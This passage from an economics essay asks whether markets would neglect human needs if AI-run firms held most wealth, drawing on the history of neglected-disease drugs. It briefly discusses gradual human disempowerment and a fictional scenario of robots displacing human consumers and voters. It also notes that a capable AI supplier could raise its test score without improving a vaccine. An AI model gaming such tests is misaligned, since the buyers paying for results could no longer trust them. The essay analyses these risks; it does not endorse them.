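In this model, if every buyer spends a tenth of its income on renting land, landowners collect a tenth of all income. Humans who still owned all the land would therefore receive at least a tenth of all income, whatever happened to wages. If humans received only 1% of all income, they could own at most a tenth of the land. So the bad outcome for land requires humans to have sold, lost or given away most of what they now own. Human tenants are more exposed, because they would pay the higher rents whoever owned the land.

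Research could behave like either good. If every input became a thousand times more expensive, the medicine would cost $1,250 billion to develop, and nobody would develop it for $20 billion, even though humans would be ten times richer than before. A single scarce input could have the same effect. Suppose AI makes 98% of today's development work free, but the remaining 2%, or $25 million, pays for something whose price rises a thousandfold with the economy. Development would then cost $25 billion, still more than the $20 billion available.

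Nobody knows which inputs would be scarce in such an economy. Energy and computing power are the obvious candidates, because every AI firm would want them. Clinical trials have trouble finding volunteers now, but buyers who don't need human medicines would have no reason to bid for those volunteers.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might stop producing resource-intensive goods for humans if humans command an ever-smaller share of economic resources. In this model, that happens only if human spending also falls in absolute terms, or if richer buyers bid up the price of something needed to make the goods. The history of neglected diseases supports this narrower warning. The manufacturer dropped eflornithine because sales to African patients were too small to justify production, and they would have been too small even if Europe and America had been poorer.

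Average human spending could rise tenfold while most people became poorer, if a few owners accounted for nearly all of it. In the "dual" economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, the human part keeps running on human work and human-owned machines while the AI part grows beside it. They think inequality among humans might therefore be fairly limited after an early increase. That would help most people only if the human part could still afford its land and energy.

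### Four predictions

The cases and the model together suggest the following:

1. Humans will get products cheaply as a by-product wherever AI-run firms need the same thing. Electricity, transport, building materials and computer security are plausible examples. Medicine, food and schooling are not.
2. For things that only humans need, the absolute amount that humans can spend will decide what gets made, compared with the cost of developing and supplying it. The number of people in need will matter only through their money, or through the money of someone who pays for them.
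3. Goods in fixed supply will go mainly to the richer party, to the extent that it wants them. This also applies for a time to new products while factories are catching up with demand.
4. Where markets leave humans without something, correction will depend on the goodwill of those who have the money, except where humans can still rely on law or on property of their own.

The prediction about absolute spending is milder than it may look, because most of what people need already exists, including wheat and HIV drugs that are cheap to make. But people will also need new inventions, because bacteria become resistant to old antibiotics, crop pests evolve and new viruses appear. A group that could pay to maintain old inventions but not to develop new ones would gradually become less protected against disease and crop loss.

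Scarcity would probably show up first in prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect resource-intensive goods for people to become more expensive, gradually and unevenly, before some necessities become unavailable. AI could make thinking very cheap at the same time, so entertainment and even some medicines might be plentiful, and someone who can't afford rent could still have an excellent AI doctor.

The predictions about absolute spending and fixed supply follow mostly from arithmetic, and they hold for any buyers who compete for inputs and pay market prices. The other two depend on what AI owners would need and care about. The medical record is weaker evidence for those two, because both donors and recipients were human.

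### What AI owners might not share with us

Because rich and poor people have the same bodies, research for patients in New York could save patients in Malawi. Even a horse's worm was similar enough to a human one to lead to a drug for river blindness. AI systems don't catch pneumonia, and if their owners were not human, those owners would have little reason of their own to study malaria or heart disease. The largest source of help in the cases above would mostly disappear. Some research for other purposes might still help humans by accident, since a firm that grew materials in yeast, for example, would learn some biology. But humans would depend on such accidents more than poor patients have, and for poor patients they often didn't happen.

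Sympathy was also much of the reason patients got these drugs. Viewers of *60 Minutes* could recognise a dying patient as someone like them, and Merck's managers knew how their employees would feel about abandoning a drug that prevented blindness. An AI owner might feel no such sympathy. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Ivermectin suggests that even cattle get good medicine for the diseases that cost their owners money, but people who produced nothing for anybody would not have that protection.

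However, developers could build AI systems to care about humans, which no one could do with a drug company's shareholders. Such a system might be a more reliable donor than any government, since it would not have to win elections and need not stop giving when a disease became rare. The nearest precedent would be a dog owner who pays more for a safer worming drug. This is comforting, but the dog has no say in which treatment the owner chooses.

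Goodwill might also be hard to maintain in a competitive economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth as a goal, even at people's expense. A related problem doesn't depend on the paper's wider case against growth. An AI owner that gave part of its wealth to humans every year would gradually fall behind one that earned the same return and gave nothing, so demand-weighted selection would favour the less generous owner. The generous owner could still give away more each year in absolute terms, so humans might do well even as its share of wealth shrank.

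The human share of wealth could fall even if AI owners were generous. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons, promise their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them. Humans still become a small minority of consumers and then of voters, while stock markets become dominated by industries in which robots serve robots. The scenario is fictional and its steps could fail, but it illustrates why humans' voting power matters as much as the money they are given.

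Humans' greatest advantage over the poor patients of the past is political. People with river blindness had no vote in the countries that could have paid for their drug, whereas Americans with rare diseases could vote in theirs and got a law passed within a few years of organising. Humans begin with every vote in the world, and would be in a similar position to those Americans for as long as AI systems could not vote and governments obeyed elections. But governments may not keep obeying elections if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, states serve their citizens partly because they need them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly argues that people in rich countries have had leverage because they were essential to creating wealth; without that leverage, their votes might be worth less.

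Humans also start with all the property, and could use it to set the terms on which AI-run firms later serve them. Poor patients never had that opportunity, so if humans take it, the record of neglected diseases is too pessimistic a forecast.

### How far AI could cut the cost of a drug

In the model, the cost of a new medicine stayed fixed or rose. AI could instead lower that cost, and then even people with little money might be able to pay for what they need. Diseases of the poor are a good place to look for early signs of this, because cheaper research should help most where lack of money was the obstacle.

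Discovery has become easier. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that its Claude models can design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as well as or better than leading human experts. That work used up to $10,000 of computing per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). In September 2026 the company released versions of more than 30 open-source biology models that run about four times as fast as the originals on average. Anyone can use them, including a laboratory working on Chagas disease, so this is a familiar kind of spillover.

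Even if the price of that computing rose a thousandfold, it would cost $10 million per target, under 1% of the cost of a successful drug. Humans with a small share of wealth could probably still afford at least this step.

Researchers on neglected diseases are using such tools, with more modest results. *Integrating molecular similarity and AlphaFold-based structural alignment for target discovery* (2026) tested a method for identifying which part of the Chagas parasite a compound attacks. The method found the right target in six of eight known cases, but performed poorly with unfamiliar types of molecule and poorly described targets. DNDi has used protein predictions from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a problem with a leishmaniasis drug that standard laboratory methods could not solve. Health Policy Watch's *DNDi and Atomwise collaborate to advance drug development using AI* describes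 an older project in which an AI company gave DNDi free compounds to test against Chagas disease. This help was useful, but the company could have ended it at any time.

Some AI companies have begun developing drugs themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic will do early research, up to human trials, on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The article calls these diseases neglected, but the only ones that Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names in its summary are rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Those are better described as rare diseases, because they also occur in rich countries, where insurers pay very high prices for a successful drug. The choice is therefore weak evidence that AI will lead companies to work on the diseases of the poor. Commercial pressure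 is another reason for doubt. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* observes that the company, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, now has to show investors growth and profits.

The later stages are proving harder to speed up. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, said at the event where Anthropic announced its programmes that a finished drug candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval. About 40% of that time is spent on operations and waiting for information, which he thinks AI could cut sharply. The rest is the time that animals, cells and patients take to respond, which won't shrink much, so he expects the process to take seven or eight years in future. He also thinks the success rate could double from 8% to 16%, but says the greatest difficulty is still knowing whether a drug acts on the right biological target.

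Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, has also said that AI cannot shorten clinical trials, according to Dataconomy. In late 2025 he told Tech Brew that the first wave of AI-designed drugs was just entering early trials and that it was too soon to judge them.

In 2005, DNDi identified fexinidazole, a pill taken for ten days to treat sleeping sickness. It began trials in 2009 and obtained a positive opinion from European regulators in 2018. Doing the laboratory work instantly would have saved at most four of those thirteen years.

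Other costs also remain after a drug has been discovered:

- Trials have to go where the patients are. DNDi ran 13 in 2025, at 41 sites in 16 countries, with 1,796 participants.
- Somebody has to work out how to manufacture the drug reliably. DNDi says that every year regulators reject medicines already shown to be safe and effective because of faults in how they are made.
- Each country has its own requirements for registration.
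- Health workers still have to find and treat the patients.

*Reforming the research and development ecosystem for neglected diseases* (Center for Policy Impact, 2024) is more optimistic than Narasimhan about some of these stages. It estimates that AI can cut discovery time to less than a year and discovery costs by a factor of up to 50. Permanent networks of trial sites and shared data on untreated patients could together cut trial costs by 40 to 60%.

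We can roughly estimate what the best of these figures would mean for the hypothetical disease of the poor. Suppose $50 million of that project's $150 million was for discovery and $100 million was for trials, and that the chance of success doubles, as Narasimhan hopes.

| Invented example | Without AI | With the most hopeful savings |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $50 million | $1 million |
| Trials | $100 million | $40 million |
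| Chance of success | 12% | 24% |
| Expected margin from ten million patients at $5 each | $6 million | $12 million |
| Shortfall | $144 million | $29 million |
| Margin per patient needed to break even | $125 | About $17 |

A commercial firm would still not develop the drug, since the patients can spare only $5. But a donor could cover the shortfall on each project with a fifth of the money, and twice as many projects would succeed, so the same grants would pay for about ten times as many successful drugs. On these figures, AI would do much more for donors than for the market. It would also prevent some of the neglect predicted for people in the richer future economy, because a lower fixed cost of development lets less spending support a new medicine.

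Cheap ideas for drugs do not by themselves attract the money to develop them. The COVID Moonshot, an open project that began during the pandemic, used AI to help design an antiviral pill. Its organisers expected a few hundred suggestions from chemists around the world and received more than 18,000. They published every result free of patents, but no manufacturer or funder wanted to pay for development, because a competitor might patent a slightly altered molecule and take control of it. DNDi and its partners eventually filed a narrow patent that prevents this, and now offer open licences to any manufacturer. They nominated the antiviral for further development in 2025, about five years after the project began, and it had yet to be tested in people.

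### Grants, purchase promises and ownership

If markets neglected something that only humans need, such as a vaccine against a new virus, the remedies devised for poor patients could be reused. However, no published scheme has been designed for humanity as the poorer party, and any prediction of how well each remedy would work is an inference.

Push funding could start immediately, and humans might pay for it themselves. Ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug, is an encouraging precedent because middle-income countries helped pay for a drug they needed. Existing cures cost nearly $100,000 in some countries. The health ministries of Malaysia and Thailand co-sponsored trials of ravidasvir combined with another antiviral, DNDi coordinated the trials, and an Egyptian manufacturer agreed in advance to an affordable price. Malaysia approved the treatment in 2021 at $300 to $500 for a 12-week course. Devex's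 *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* reports that DNDi increasingly seeks money from governments in the global south because their own people have the diseases.

Humans with ten times their present wealth could fund drug research on a far larger scale, but research prices might rise with the economy. Today $1 billion would cover most of the cost of developing a new drug, but it would cover less than a thousandth if costs rose a thousandfold. A permanent fund would therefore need a percentage of the whole economy's income instead of a fixed sum, and humans could guarantee that only by taxing or owning part of what AI produces.

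A buyer who pays for results needs only to test the finished vaccine, while a grant-maker has to judge the proposal. This advantage of pull funding would grow as AI became more capable, because people might be unable to judge a research plan written by a system that knew far more biology than they did. The test would have to be very good, since a capable supplier could find ways to raise its score without improving the vaccine. The buyer would also need some way to hold a much richer supplier to its contract. Gavi could rely on the World Bank, English law and arbitrators in The Hague, and all of these would have to keep working for humans.

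Neither kind of funding helps much when supply is fixed, as COVAX found when it tried to buy early vaccine doses. In the invented economy, doubling every human's money would raise the human share of land from 1% to about 2%. Owning the scarce good is far more effective. India received the Serum Institute's vaccines in 2021 because the factories were there and its government could forbid exports. People who owned their homes and the land that fed them would likewise not have to outbid AI firms for them every year, although they would still have to turn down very tempting offers to sell.

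A government could also ration scarce goods directly. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, mainly to stop efficiency gains from leading to more consumption and environmental damage. A cap on the land or energy AI firms can use would also leave some for people, even if the firms could outbid them. But it would make the economy smaller than it might have been, which would hurt any humans who own shares in it, and firms could move to countries without a cap.

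Owning productive assets would help people get both kinds of goods, because the income from those assets would grow with the economy. This income wouldn't depend on donors or yearly campaigns, but courts would have to enforce human property rights against richer and more capable parties. Ownership would also have to be widespread, or most people would depend on the goodwill of the humans who owned the assets.

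People who expect AI to create great wealth usually expect the AI economy to support humans financially. Dario Amodei has written that the answer might be as simple as a large universal basic income, though he suspects this would be only a small part of a solution. O'Neill and colleagues favour a basic income and a wealth tax, and add that redistribution would sustain demand for the goods AI produces. That gives businesses a selfish reason to support redistribution, but only while humans are their main customers. When humans account for 1% of spending, a firm that lost all its human customers might lose little revenue.

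The cost would be small for whoever paid it. In the invented economy, a 1% levy on the other buyers' spending would raise $990 trillion, nearly doubling what humans have. But that doesn't mean anyone would pay it. Rich countries could easily have afforded ivermectin for Africa, and Merck still could not find a buyer.
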